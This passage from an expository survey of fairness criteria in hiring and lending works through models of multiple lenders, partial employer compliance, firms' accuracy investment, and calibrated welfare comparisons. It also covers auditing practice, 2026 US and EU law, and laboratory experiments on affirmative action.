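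This happens because the lenders' choices can overlap more in one group than in the other. Suppose two lenders each accept half of the qualified applicants in both groups. If they accept the same people in group B but different people in group A, half of the qualified applicants in B get a loan and all of those in A do. The gap in the market's TPR is then 50 percentage points, the most two lenders can produce while each has the same TPR in both groups. Ten lenders that each accept a tenth of the qualified applicants could produce a gap of 90 points.

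Such a gap also affects who becomes qualified. Suppose two lenders use the running example's score with a threshold of 0.6 for everyone, so each accepts 64% of qualified and 16% of unqualified applicants in both groups. They have independent information about members of group A but rely on the same thin credit file for members of group B. An applicant needs only one loan, which is worth 1.

| | Qualified, accepted by at least one lender | Unqualified, accepted by at least one lender | Incentive to qualify |
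|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 87% | 29% | 0.58 |
| Group B | 64% | 16% | 0.48 |

Each lender satisfies equalized odds, but the two groups still have different incentives to qualify. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups and the lenders keep their thresholds, 58% of group A and 48% of group B will qualify. The proof that equalized odds removes the gap in qualification rates therefore fails when there are several firms, unless the criterion applies to the market's error rates instead of each firm's.

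Correcting each lender separately can make the market less equal. If each lender accepted 87% of group B's qualified applicants and 64% of group A's, each would violate equal opportunity, but 87% of the qualified applicants in both groups would get a loan from at least one lender. Requiring each lender to accept 64% in both groups would then create the gap in the table. To prevent this, a regulator has to combine records from all the lenders, because no single lender's records show how often another lender accepts the people it rejects.

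With one firm, equalized odds ranks well because it guarantees equal incentives. It loses that advantage when firms compete, and any ranking of the criteria then depends on what information the firms share about each group.

### When only some employers adopt parity

Employers may also follow different rules, and applicants can choose between them. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2021) simulate a job market with 50 employers. In each round, 1,250 new applicants enter, everyone without a job applies to one employer, and each employer hires ten people. Applicants leave if they have no job after ten rounds. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and group B's average is 0.3 below group A's.

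Employers who do not comply hire the ten highest scorers. Those who comply use one of two versions of demographic parity:

- **Global parity:** group B's expected share of hires equals its share of all applicants in the market.
- **Local parity:** group B's expected share of hires equals its share of the applicants to that employer.

If applicants choose employers at random, each additional employer that complies moves the market toward parity by the same amount. The result changes if applicants adapt by applying more often to the kind of employer that accepted more members of their group in the previous round.

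| Group B's share of applicants | Global parity | Local parity |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | The first 80% of employers close about half the gap | The first 20% have practically no effect, and about 30% are enough for full parity |
| 50% | The first 80% have no effect | The change happens between 40% and 50% |

Under global parity, members of group B move to the employers that comply, but these employers make a fixed proportion of their hires from the group, however many of its members apply. The other employers receive fewer applications from group B and hire fewer of its members, which cancels much of the benefit.

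The tipping point under local parity follows from simple arithmetic. With no compliance, a member of group B is about 75% as likely to get a job as a member of group A, so a group that makes up 25% of applicants gets 20% of the jobs. When some employers comply, almost all of group B applies to them, and members of group A mostly apply elsewhere. If 20% of employers comply and group B fills all their jobs, it still has 20% of the jobs, so it gains only when more than 20% of employers comply. For a group that makes up half of applicants, the same calculation gives a tipping point of 43%, which is within the range where the simulation's outcome changes.

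Local parity thus achieves equal selection rates across the market by segregating it. Employers who do not comply hire nobody from group B, because nobody from that group applies. Dai and colleagues point out that this conflicts with two common reasons for affirmative action, diversity and integration. It could also mislead an auditor, because under global parity each group has similar acceptance rates at both kinds of employer, so employers who comply may look no fairer than the others.

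The number of hires per round is fixed in this market and applicants choose only where to apply, so the total reward to applicants is the same under every rule. Parity affects only who receives it and how high the hires' scores are. If applicants could also choose their effort, local parity would create separate contests when few employers complied, much like those of Emelianov and colleagues. But the number of places open to group B would depend on how many employers complied, not on the group's size.

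A welfare comparison that assumes every firm complies may therefore be of little use for judging a voluntary standard. Even if parity produces the highest welfare when all employers adopt it, it may produce none of that gain when a fifth of them do.

### What a requirement does to accuracy

Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, let the firm decide how much to spend on making its score accurate, whereas the models so far have taken the score as fixed. They compare equal opportunity with the colour-blind rule, which they regard as the current requirement in US law. They find that the firm gains less from accuracy under equal opportunity and so invests less in it. In some markets, even the group that equal opportunity is meant to protect is worse off.

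In their model, the firm chooses a learning effort s, which stands for collecting data and building better models. More effort separates the scores of qualified and unqualified applicants in both groups, but faster in group A. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Applicants' qualifications are fixed. The firm would lose money on either group if it accepted everyone in it.

This example uses the model's formulas with invented numbers. The two groups are the same size, and half of each is qualified. The firm gains 1 from each qualified hire and loses 1.5 on each unqualified one. In group A, qualified applicants' scores are spread evenly between s and 1, and unqualified applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 − s. In group B, 0.8s replaces s. The effort costs the firm 0.775 × s/(1 − s) per pair of applicants, one from each group.

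| Rule | Effort s | TPR, A / B | FPR, A / B | Incentive to qualify, A / B | Profit (colour-blind = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind | 0.39 | 64% / 57% | 0% / 11% | 0.64 / 0.45 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity, effort unchanged | 0.39 | 64% / 64% | 0% / 19% | 0.64 / 0.45 | 19 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.26 | 35% / 35% | 0% / 9% | 0.35 / 0.26 | 55 |
| Equalized odds | 0.07 | 6% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 0.06 / 0.06 | 4 |

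If the firm's effort stays the same, equal opportunity raises the TPR in group B from 57% to 64%, but it also forces the firm to accept more unqualified applicants from that group. Whenever greater accuracy allows the firm to accept more qualified members of group A, the firm has to match the increase in group B, where the score is worse. The firm therefore earns less from each improvement and cuts its effort by about a third. With a less accurate score, it accepts fewer people from both groups, and group B's TPR falls to 35%.

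The firm and both groups are worse off than under the colour-blind rule, so that rule ranks first for any positive weights on their welfare. Equalized odds ranks last in this example. It limits accuracy for group A to what the firm can achieve for group B, so the firm has hardly any reason to learn. Applicants in both groups have the same incentives, but these are close to zero.

Group B sometimes gains from equal opportunity. If the firm loses 1.05 instead of 1.5 on an unqualified hire, equal opportunity raises the group's TPR from 83% to 92%, because the firm reduces its effort only slightly. Fu and colleagues prove that the protected group's TPR falls when the expected loss from its unqualified members is high enough relative to the expected gain from its qualified ones. In the riskiest markets, according to a supplement, *“Un”Fair ML Algorithms*, equal opportunity never raises the protected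 group's TPR. At the same effort, the firm's threshold for that group is then as low under a colour-blind rule as under equal opportunity, so the only remaining effect of equal opportunity is the loss of accuracy from the firm's reduced effort.

Some evidence supports the assumption that firms predict better for one group. On loan applications from the lending site Prosper, Fu and colleagues' best model predicted repayment with 73% accuracy for men and 65% for women. Fu and colleagues also extend the main result to groups of different sizes, two periods, and perfect competition. In the two-period version, lending to more people in the first period improves the data in the second, but the firm still learns less under a rule that lowers the protected group's threshold.

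Another extension assumes that applicants respond to equal opportunity in a way that makes the protected group as qualified as the other group. The firm still invests less than under the colour-blind rule. Fu and colleagues appear to base this assumption on Komiyama and Shimao's theorem, which concerns equalized odds. In the table, group B's incentive under equal opportunity is weaker than group A's and much weaker than its own under the colour-blind rule. If applicants could respond, fewer would qualify in both groups, which would add to the loss.

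### Whether parity can improve a firm's data

Hardt and colleagues predicted the opposite, that a fairness requirement would encourage the firm to improve its data on the protected group. Fu and colleagues' model cannot fully test this, because the firm makes a single effort that improves the score for both groups. In practice, a firm might buy data that help only with group B, such as rent payment records for people who have never had a loan.

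One can test the prediction by calculating how much the firm in the table would gain from slightly better data on group B. If its effort stays at 0.39, it gains about 15% more under equal opportunity than under the colour-blind rule, and 53% more under equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues are therefore right about a firm that cannot change its general accuracy, perhaps because it buys a standard score from a credit bureau.

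But if the firm can also reduce its effort, the prediction fails in this example. Better data on group B are then worth 43% less under equal opportunity than under the colour-blind rule, because the firm accepts fewer people and has less use for information about them. Even in the milder market, where group B gains from equal opportunity, the data are worth about 7% less. A regulator relying on Hardt and colleagues' argument would have to prevent firms from cutting back elsewhere, for instance by setting a minimum standard of accuracy.

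Without any requirement, firms may also neglect data on some groups. Elzayn and Fish (2019), in *The Effects of Competition and Regulation on Fairness in Data-Driven Markets*, show that a monopoly invests different amounts in data on different groups. Competition may not remove this inequality and can make it worse. Their model covers services such as speech recognition, where users, like the firm, want accuracy, but not loans, where an unqualified applicant may benefit from the lender's mistake.

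Better data also doesn't always help a firm in a competitive market. In the experiments in *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), a provider with better data than its one rival gained market share only if it chose its classifier first. With more than two providers, a provider that had better data and chose first could lose market share.

The way a regulator measures fairness also affects a firm's incentive to collect data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that some measures give a group more weight as its share of the data grows. If a firm collects more data on a minority, a model that used to pass can fail even though its decisions haven't changed. This discourages the firm from collecting data that would improve its predictions for that minority. Other measures encourage the firm to collect more data if its model really performs about equally well for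 all groups, because better estimates make this easier to show.

Fu and colleagues conclude that regulators should try to reduce the difference in accuracy itself. In their model, if the score were equally informative about both groups, the colour-blind rule would already satisfy equal opportunity, and requiring equal opportunity would no longer reduce the firm's return to learning. A regulator could narrow the difference by paying for better data on group B.

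## Comparisons calibrated to real data

Which rule gives the highest welfare depends on how accurate the score is for each group, how much effort or money applicants need to qualify, and what each side gains from a hire. The examples so far have mostly used invented values, but two studies take some values from US data and assume the rest. Komiyama and Shimao compare the welfare of an employer and its applicants under four rules. Liu and colleagues, in their 2019 work on investment, use credit scores to compare a single lending rule for all groups with separate rules for each group.

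### An imaginary employer and a real survey

Komiyama and Shimao take their applicants from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed a group of Americans since 1997. They use 2,028 white and 782 Black respondents, and count anyone with a grade average of at least 3.0 as qualified.

The imaginary employer cannot see these grades, so it predicts them from information collected in 1997, when the respondents were teenagers, about their school records, their own and their friends' behaviour, and where they lived. Komiyama and Shimao train a linear model on two thirds of the respondents and use the other third to measure how its scores differ between qualified and unqualified people in each group.

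The payoffs come from average incomes in 2015, which were $53,097 for people with high grades, $40,604 for people with low grades, and $46,640 overall. The employer pays the overall average, so it gains $6,457 from a qualified hire and loses $6,036 on an unqualified one. An accepted applicant gains $6,036, the difference between the overall average and the average for people with low grades. Costs of qualifying are spread evenly from zero to the strongest incentive that any threshold gives either group.

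The table shows welfare, in dollars per applicant, at the best equilibrium Komiyama and Shimao found under each rule. The applicants' share is total welfare minus the firm's.

| Rule | Gap in qualification rates | Firm | Applicants | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 12.8% | 1564.8 | 846.4 | 2411.2 |
| Unconstrained | 9.8% | 1614.3 | 724.3 | 2338.6 |
| Colour-blind | 8.8% | 1596.9 | 707.8 | 2304.7 |
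| Equalized odds | 0% | 1004.3 | 407.9 | 1412.2 |

The four rules rank in exactly opposite orders by welfare and by equality, so the choice between them depends on how much welfare per applicant one would give up to narrow the gap by a percentage point. Demographic parity is best if that amount is below $24, the unconstrained rule if it is between $24 and $34, the colour-blind rule if it is between $34 and $101, and equalized odds if it is above $101.

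Komiyama and Shimao attribute parity's high welfare to the starting thresholds. In the best equilibrium, these thresholds are below the level at which the incentive to qualify peaks, so a stricter threshold leads more people to qualify. Parity makes the employer stricter with white applicants, who are 72% of the total, and more lenient with Black applicants. More white applicants then qualify, which can raise total welfare, but the lower standard weakens Black applicants' incentive to qualify, and the gap between the groups widens.

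Compared with the unconstrained rule, parity costs the firm $50 per applicant and gives applicants $122 on average. The paper does not divide this gain by race, but a stricter threshold makes white applicants worse off on average, so Black applicants' total gain must exceed the net gain for all applicants. This amounts to at least $439 per Black applicant. As in a patronizing equilibrium, Black applicants gain from a lower standard that gives them less reason to qualify.

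Equalized odds reduces total welfare by 40%, with the firm losing 38% and applicants 44%. The model predicts white respondents' grades better than Black respondents' grades, perhaps because minimizing total error fits the larger group more closely. To meet equalized odds by post-processing, the employer has to use the more accurate scores for white applicants less effectively. If the scores were equally informative about both groups, the best equilibrium would be the same with and without equalized odds, because the simulation gives both groups the same costs. The 40% loss therefore depends on the employer having worse information about Black applicants, and better data on them could reduce it.

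### How reliable the figures are

Komiyama and Shimao state in their introduction that all three requirements tend to reduce welfare, but in their table parity raises it by 3%. They argue in an appendix that parity can raise welfare when the disadvantaged group is very small. Black respondents make up 28% of the sample, so this explanation fits the result only loosely.

The paper also does not show whether the simulation used the printed welfare formula, which has the wrong sign on costs, or a correct one. The published figures are some evidence on this if the table's second row of dollar amounts is the firm's welfare, as its caption indicates.

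1. The firm earns $1,614 per applicant under the unconstrained rule, and a qualified hire brings it $6,457. Qualified hires must therefore make up at least 25% of all applicants.
2. At $6,036 each, the rewards of these hires alone come to $1,509 per applicant.
3. The applicants' share in the table is only $724, so Komiyama and Shimao must have subtracted costs.
4. When costs are spread evenly from zero, people who qualify pay half the incentive on average. Their total cost therefore cannot exceed half the rewards of the qualified hires, which leaves applicants with at least $754.

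The published share is $30 below this minimum, which assumes a perfect score. The same calculation gives a shortfall of about $40 under the colour-blind rule and $60 under equalized odds, so the figures do not quite follow from the stated payoffs, even with the correct sign. Parity's $73 lead over the unconstrained rule is not much larger than these discrepancies, though the $926 loss under equalized odds is much larger.

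Sampling error is another reason to doubt the small differences. Komiyama and Shimao's test set, a third of the data, contains only about 260 Black respondents. If 100 of them were qualified and the acceptance rates were near 50%, the estimate of TPR − FPR would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or about $750 in the incentive to qualify. The paper reports no margins of error, and a different random split of the respondents could change the order of the top three rules.

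It also reports only the best equilibrium under each rule, and the ranking may differ for other equilibria. Komiyama and Shimao write that their results are not very sensitive to the settings as long as there are several equilibria, but they publish no results for other settings.

The cost distribution is an assumption too. Komiyama and Shimao leave out people whose costs exceed the strongest possible incentive, since they would never qualify. But these people may still apply, which lowers the share of qualified applicants and makes the firm stricter with everyone.

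Costs spread in this way can also make an equilibrium unstable. With the running example's score, the equilibrium qualification rate would be 75%, but if the firm always responded to the latest rate, the rate would almost never settle there. It would keep changing without a regular pattern, and welfare would average 0.59 per applicant instead of 1.27. Komiyama and Shimao do not test whether their equilibria are stable.

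The survey incomes are a weak basis for the model's payoffs. Survey respondents with high grades earn more than the imaginary employer pays, yet in the model they would earn only $40,604 if the employer rejected them. The income difference between people with high and low grades may also reflect family background or ability, so it does not show how much the grades themselves are worth to an employer.

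The most serious limitation is that nobody in the survey chose how hard to study in response to these hiring rules. The data show how well the teenagers' characteristics predict their grades, but how the grades would change comes entirely from the model. Komiyama and Shimao could at least have compared the qualification rates in the simulated equilibria with the actual share of each group that had high grades, but they do not report doing so.

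The simulation also leaves out equal opportunity. Any rule that meets equalized odds also meets equal opportunity, so if qualification rates stayed the same, the firm would earn at least as much under equal opportunity. Equal opportunity might therefore avoid much of the loss, depending on how applicants respond.

### Credit scores and separate rules

Liu and colleagues use a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve published in summary form. The data cover white, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. A borrower counts as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months.

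In the simulation, people can invest in acquiring the means to repay a loan. Everyone who invests repays, and everyone else defaults. Liu and colleagues rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, then fit smooth curves to each group's scores, separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. The curves for repayers and defaulters overlap considerably, so no lending rule can separate them perfectly.

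They first spread the costs evenly between 0 and 1 and set the reward at 1. Moving from a common rule to separate rules then raises the qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowers those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, each by less than 3 percentage points. The two rules also differed little in the youth survey, where the colour-blind rule changed welfare by 1.4% and the gap by one percentage point.

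The results change when costs cluster around two values, which Liu and colleagues test for Asian and Hispanic borrowers. With separate rules, Asian borrowers have several stable qualification rates when the cost distribution peaks at 0.57 and 0.63, and Hispanic borrowers do when it peaks at 0.57 and 0.74. If the starting rate is too low or too high, one of the groups can end up with a much lower rate than under a common rule.

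All these simulations use the same scores, so the repayment data cannot show which result to expect. An analyst would need to know how costs are distributed, and credit records do not contain this information.

Liu and colleagues also simulate subsidies that lower the average cost for Black borrowers, keeping it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lowering the cost generally raises the Black qualification rate under both common and separate rules, until the rate starts to cycle. Under a common rule, large subsidies also reduce other groups' qualification rates. This can't happen under separate rules because the groups don't affect each other.

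These simulations measure qualification rates instead of welfare and omit demographic parity and equalized odds, so they do not rank the fairness criteria. Liu and colleagues present them as illustrations and warn against using them to recommend policies. They note that a business owner who has done everything right may still default after an economic shock, and that an experiment on a real application would require randomized trials.

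### How to estimate a comparison

An analyst with access to a firm's records could do better than either study by working through these steps.

1. **Estimate error rates.** Define qualification by something the firm can observe later, such as performance after a year. Estimate TPR and FPR for each group at every threshold, with margins of error. Firms normally learn only about the people they accept, but a firm can accept a few low scorers at random. If it accepts 2% of them, each one stands for 50 similar applicants.
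2. **Set a range for the payoffs.** Include what qualified and unqualified applicants would earn elsewhere, and any harm to people outside the firm.
3. **Bound the cost distribution.** If 60% of a group qualify when the incentive is 0.48, then 60% have a cost of 0.48 or less. Each incentive that the group has faced gives one such point. Between two points, the analyst knows only that the share cannot fall as the cost rises.
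4. **Find every equilibrium.** Do this for each rule and for a wide selection of the cost distributions that fit the data. Record which equilibria are stable and which one the firm would reach from its current beliefs.
5. **Report the range of differences.** For each pair of rules, give the smallest and largest difference in welfare for each group and for the firm.

Suppose an analyst observes the discriminatory equilibrium of the running example without knowing anyone's costs. If the groups have the same cost distribution, the analyst can infer from their incentives and qualification rates that 20% of people have a cost of at most 0.32, and another 40% have a cost between 0.32 and 0.48.

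This is enough to predict the effect of equalized odds when the groups are equally large. The common threshold starts at 0.6 and then falls to 0.4. Both thresholds give an incentive of 0.48, and the analyst already knows that 60% qualify at that incentive. Welfare per applicant rises from somewhere between 0.42 and 0.51 to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.88. The range for the increase is much narrower, from 0.34 to 0.37, because many of the unknown costs are the same before and after.

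If group A makes up only a fifth of applicants, the analyst cannot tell from the same data whether the requirement would raise or lower welfare. The incentive under the common threshold is then 0.40, which lies between the two observed levels. If the 40% of people whose costs lie between those levels all have costs above 0.40, both groups settle at a 20% qualification rate and welfare falls by about 0.14. If they all have costs below 0.40, both groups settle at 60% and welfare rises by at least 0.56.

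Even the first prediction assumes that the groups have the same costs. Without this assumption, each group has only one observation, so anywhere from 20% to 100% of group B might qualify at an incentive of 0.48. To narrow this range, the firm could announce a lower threshold for group B in some randomly chosen places and see how many more people qualify. This could take years if qualifying means finishing a degree, and it may be illegal.

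### What auditors measure

Auditors usually collect much less data than this. The standard US test is the four-fifths (80%) rule for selection rates, and a shortfall attracts scrutiny if it is also statistically significant.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the test to about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022. The company pymetrics had screened them for 156 employers, using applicants' behaviour in online games. With all positions pooled, its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

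The result was different when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The researchers argue that auditors should test each position because US guidelines apply to individual jobs. Testing each position also makes sense in the hiring game when people train for a particular job, because their incentive depends on how that job's employer selects.

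An auditor who tests by position still cannot calculate error rates without records of how well applicants would have done the job. To train its software, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in a role as positive examples and random people from its database as negative ones. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays the games like current employees do, not necessarily that the applicant is qualified.

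A selection-rate ratio can also rank outcomes wrongly. In the earlier example with three test results, the discriminatory equilibrium would fail the four-fifths rule, even though it has higher welfare than the patronizing outcome and the bad common equilibrium, which would both pass.

Adding one figure would help a lot. If auditors also knew the share of each group's hires who turned out to be qualified, they could calculate everything in the welfare formula except investment costs, given the payoffs:

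selection rate × (ω + qualified share × v_q − unqualified share × v_u).

Both shares refer to people the firm has hired, so the calculation requires no information about rejected applicants. In the three-result example, it gives 1.25 per member of a group under the lenient standard, 0.84 under the strict one and −0.51 for the patronized group. Subtracting investment costs lowers all three figures but does not change their order. An auditor could therefore identify a patronizing outcome from ordinary personnel records. Predicting the effect of a different rule would still require error rates and costs.

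Error rates are hard to obtain on a large scale. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system developed with InfoJobs, a European employment platform with over 10 million candidates. The system can measure gaps in selection rates and in true positive rates, but true positive rates require a record of who is qualified. He and colleagues judge it infeasible to label candidates by hand for every job, and using the platform's own matching scores instead could carry the scores' biases into the definition of a qualified candidate.

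| Needed to compare welfare | US selection-rate audit | Monitoring system of He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by group | Yes | Yes, for people who disclose their group |
| Error rates by group | No | Only with labels for who is qualified |
| Rewards and the firm's payoffs | No | No |
| Costs of qualifying | No | No |

### The law in late 2026

US employers now have less reason to expect a federal agency to check even their selection rates. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact if a practice disproportionately excludes a group, even unintentionally. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business, but loses if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative that works as well.

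On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office objected that the guidelines pressure employers to consider race. The office would limit liability to practices significantly likely to reflect intentional discrimination and would presume that aptitude tests are related to the job. The opinion is not a court ruling, and the statute and earlier court decisions remain in place, so workers can still bring their own cases.

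Other agencies have followed the order. The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August 2026 (Appel 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It argued that such cases go beyond its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

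The government may also collect less data. The EEOC voted to propose ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, dates the vote to July 21 and urges readers to defend the reports by the August 24 comment deadline. The reports count employees, not applicants, so they can't show selection rates, but they do show where a group is largely absent.

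In the US, Title VII has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests since 1991, which excludes the unconstrained rule and the simplest ways of meeting demographic parity or equal opportunity. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also withdrawn its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans. The realistic starting point for a US employer in Komiyama and Shimao's table is therefore the colour-blind rule. Welfare is $107 higher under demographic parity, but the employer would have to achieve parity without separate thresholds.

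An employer can train many models and, among those that predict equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide a test for when to stop searching. In their experiments with credit and housing data, each new model after about the 60th improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Their method works for any measure with fixed upper and lower limits, so an employer with the necessary data could use it to search for the model with the highest estimated welfare.

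New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, regulates hiring algorithms through bias audits that report selection-rate ratios. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the law had limited effect, partly because employers can decide whether it covers them. City guidance also lets a vendor combine data from several employers, so an audit can miss differences between positions like those in the pymetrics data.

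The EU's AI Act goes further by classifying hiring systems as high-risk and requiring their providers to monitor them after release. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postponing them, possibly until December 2027. The Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion or a monitoring design. According to He and colleagues, passing a statistical test does not settle whether a practice is lawful, because courts also consider whether the employer can justify it.

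EU data protection law makes the monitoring harder because it generally prohibits firms from processing data on ethnicity, religion or health. The AI Act allows an exception for detecting bias during a system's development, but not after release. Applicants could consent, but they may feel unable to refuse an employer.

He and colleagues propose that an independent organization ask applicants for this information after they have received their results. It would use a random number to split each answer into two numbers that are meaningless on their own. If the code for an applicant's group is 3 and the random number is 58, the employer stores 61 and the independent organization stores −58. Their computers can then calculate rates for each group without revealing any individual's answer to either side. In a trial, the system processed 1.8 million applications in 46 minutes. Answering is voluntary,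 so the rates may be wrong if people who were rejected, or who belong to a small minority, are less willing to answer.

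## Whether people respond as the models assume

Coate and Loury note that affirmative action can end a stereotype only if members of the disadvantaged group respond to better opportunities by becoming more productive, and employers change their beliefs when they see the evidence. The welfare comparisons so far have assumed both. Laboratory experiments can test the two assumptions separately, because the experimenter sets the costs and rewards and can let a computer play one side of the market. In field studies, people have far more at stake, but researchers usually cannot observe their costs or employers' beliefs.

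### Workers facing a computerized firm

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, ran Coate and Loury's game with students as workers and a computer as the firm. In theory, demographic parity would remove the stereotype in some versions and lead to a patronizing equilibrium in others. The benign outcome appeared easily, with most of the predicted features, but the patronizing equilibrium did not appear as predicted.

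*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) used a similar design with 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne and added a final phase without the quota. Every student played a worker from the disadvantaged group. In each round, students saw a cost of qualifying, drawn at random between 0 and 100 points, and decided whether to pay it. The better job was worth 100 points more than the other. As in the earlier example with three test results, qualified workers never failed the test and unqualified workers never passed.

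There were three versions with 30 students each. The table shows how often students invested, with the model's prediction in brackets.

| Version | Before the quota | During the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 45% (10%) | 51% (40%) | 48% (40%) |
| Patronizing | 41% (10%) | 36% (20%) | 31% (10%) |
| Worsening | 59% (40%) | 46% (20%) | 48% (40%) |

Students invested more than predicted in every phase of every version, but they responded to incentives less strongly than the model predicted. The model predicted that, before the quota, the investment rate would be 30 percentage points higher in the worsening version than in the other two. The actual difference was 16 points over all rounds and 26 points in the last three. After the quota, the rate in the patronizing version was predicted to be 30 points lower than in the other two. It was 17 points lower over all rounds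 and 21 points lower in the last three. If real applicants also respond this weakly, the effect of a criterion will lie between the equilibrium prediction and the prediction for a fixed set of applicants.

It is not clear why students invested so much. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), an earlier version of Kidd and colleagues' paper, attributes it to a certainty effect, the tendency to pay extra for a sure thing. Under the quota, a qualified worker is certain to get the better job. But in Feltovich and colleagues' experiment, students' investment exceeded the prediction most before the quota, in the two versions where qualifying gave them only a 10% chance of that job. A certainty effect could explain this only if people also pay extra to escape certain rejection.

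Random mistakes don't fully explain the gap either. They would move the investment rate from the predicted 40% toward 50%, but students invested 59% of the time. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that people may try harder when they know someone is observing them or when conditions change. Investment rose at first after five of the six policy changes, but the increases tended to fade.

In the worsening version, whether the quota discouraged investment depends on the analysis. The model predicts that investment will halve, from 40% to 20%. Actual investment fell from 63% to 38%, comparing the last three rounds of each phase. A regression that controls only for the cost of investing also shows a significant drop. But Feltovich and colleagues prefer a regression that allows for a downward trend over time, and with that adjustment the quota has no significant effect.

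The raw figures don't show such a trend, since investment was higher in the last three rounds before the quota than on average, though random differences in costs may have hidden one. A comparison group that continued without a quota would have settled the question, but every session included one. The experiment therefore gives some support to the patronizing prediction, but less than the raw drop suggests.

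Feltovich and colleagues hope that over-investment outside the laboratory would wear down stereotypes that should persist in theory. In the patronizing and worsening versions, if a share π of the disadvantaged group qualifies, the quota gives its members an incentive of 0.16/(1 − π), as a fraction of the reward. This produces the patronizing equilibrium, in which 20% qualify. That equilibrium would disappear, and the groups would end up equal, if the disadvantaged group always invested at a rate more than 20 percentage points above what the incentive justified. Students came fairly close in the worsening version, where they exceeded the incentive by about 16 points over all rounds and 12 in the last three. In the patronizing version, they exceeded it by only 11 and 5 points.

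The students also didn't know that the game was about discrimination. The instructions called it an investment game, and the quota appeared only as a change in the chance of getting the better job. People who know that a policy favours their group may feel encouraged or stigmatized, and the experiment leaves this out.

Feltovich and colleagues tested only demographic parity, but their setup could also test equal opportunity. In the worsening version, equal opportunity would require a firm that is lenient with a large favoured group to be lenient with the disadvantaged group too. The incentive to qualify would then be 80% of the reward, compared with 20% under the quota. A difference this large should be easy to see even if students respond half as strongly as predicted.

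### Firms that form their own beliefs

A computerized firm updates its beliefs as programmed. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) had people play both workers and firms, with 268 participants in 15 sessions at the University of California, Irvine. Workers were labelled green or purple. In each round, a worker decided whether to pay for training while a firm, which saw only the worker's colour, decided whether to hire. Hiring paid off for the firm if the worker had at least a two-thirds chance of having trained.

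For the first ten rounds, training cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600, which made it a bad investment for purple workers whatever the firm did. Over the next ten rounds, when training cost everyone 200, 86% of green workers and 61% of purple ones trained, and firms hired 87% and 57% of them. By the last of these rounds, the hiring rates were 79% and 43%. This supports Arrow's central claim that a stereotype can sustain itself once the groups differ only in their history.

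In three of the 15 sessions, the gap in hiring was not statistically significant once costs were equal. Dianat and colleagues left these sessions out of their main analysis of affirmative action, but they report that including them does not change the conclusions.

Firms then received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. It was 200 tokens for ten rounds in some sessions, 900 tokens for ten rounds in others, and 200 tokens for 20 rounds in the rest. Ten more rounds followed without the subsidy. The beliefs in the table are the firms' average estimates of the chance that a purple worker had trained.

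| Subsidy | Hired during, green / purple | Hired after, green / purple | Trained after, green / purple | Belief before / during / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 rounds | 73% / 70% | 72% / 42% | 80% / 48% | 49% / 58% / 51% |
| 900 tokens, 10 rounds | 83% / 86% | 93% / 47% | 99% / 50% | 51% / 60% / 49% |
| 200 tokens, 20 rounds | 90% / 98% | 94% / 76% | 100% / 72% | 66% / 87% / 83% |

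Every subsidy removed the gap in hiring while it lasted, and the gap returned afterwards. Firms' beliefs about whether workers had trained explain most of this. With a subsidy of 200 tokens, a firm needs only a 50% chance that the worker has trained to justify hiring. Firms put that chance at 58% on average, which was high enough for hiring during the ten-round subsidy but too low once it ended. Firms mostly acted sensibly given their beliefs, which changed much less than their hiring did.

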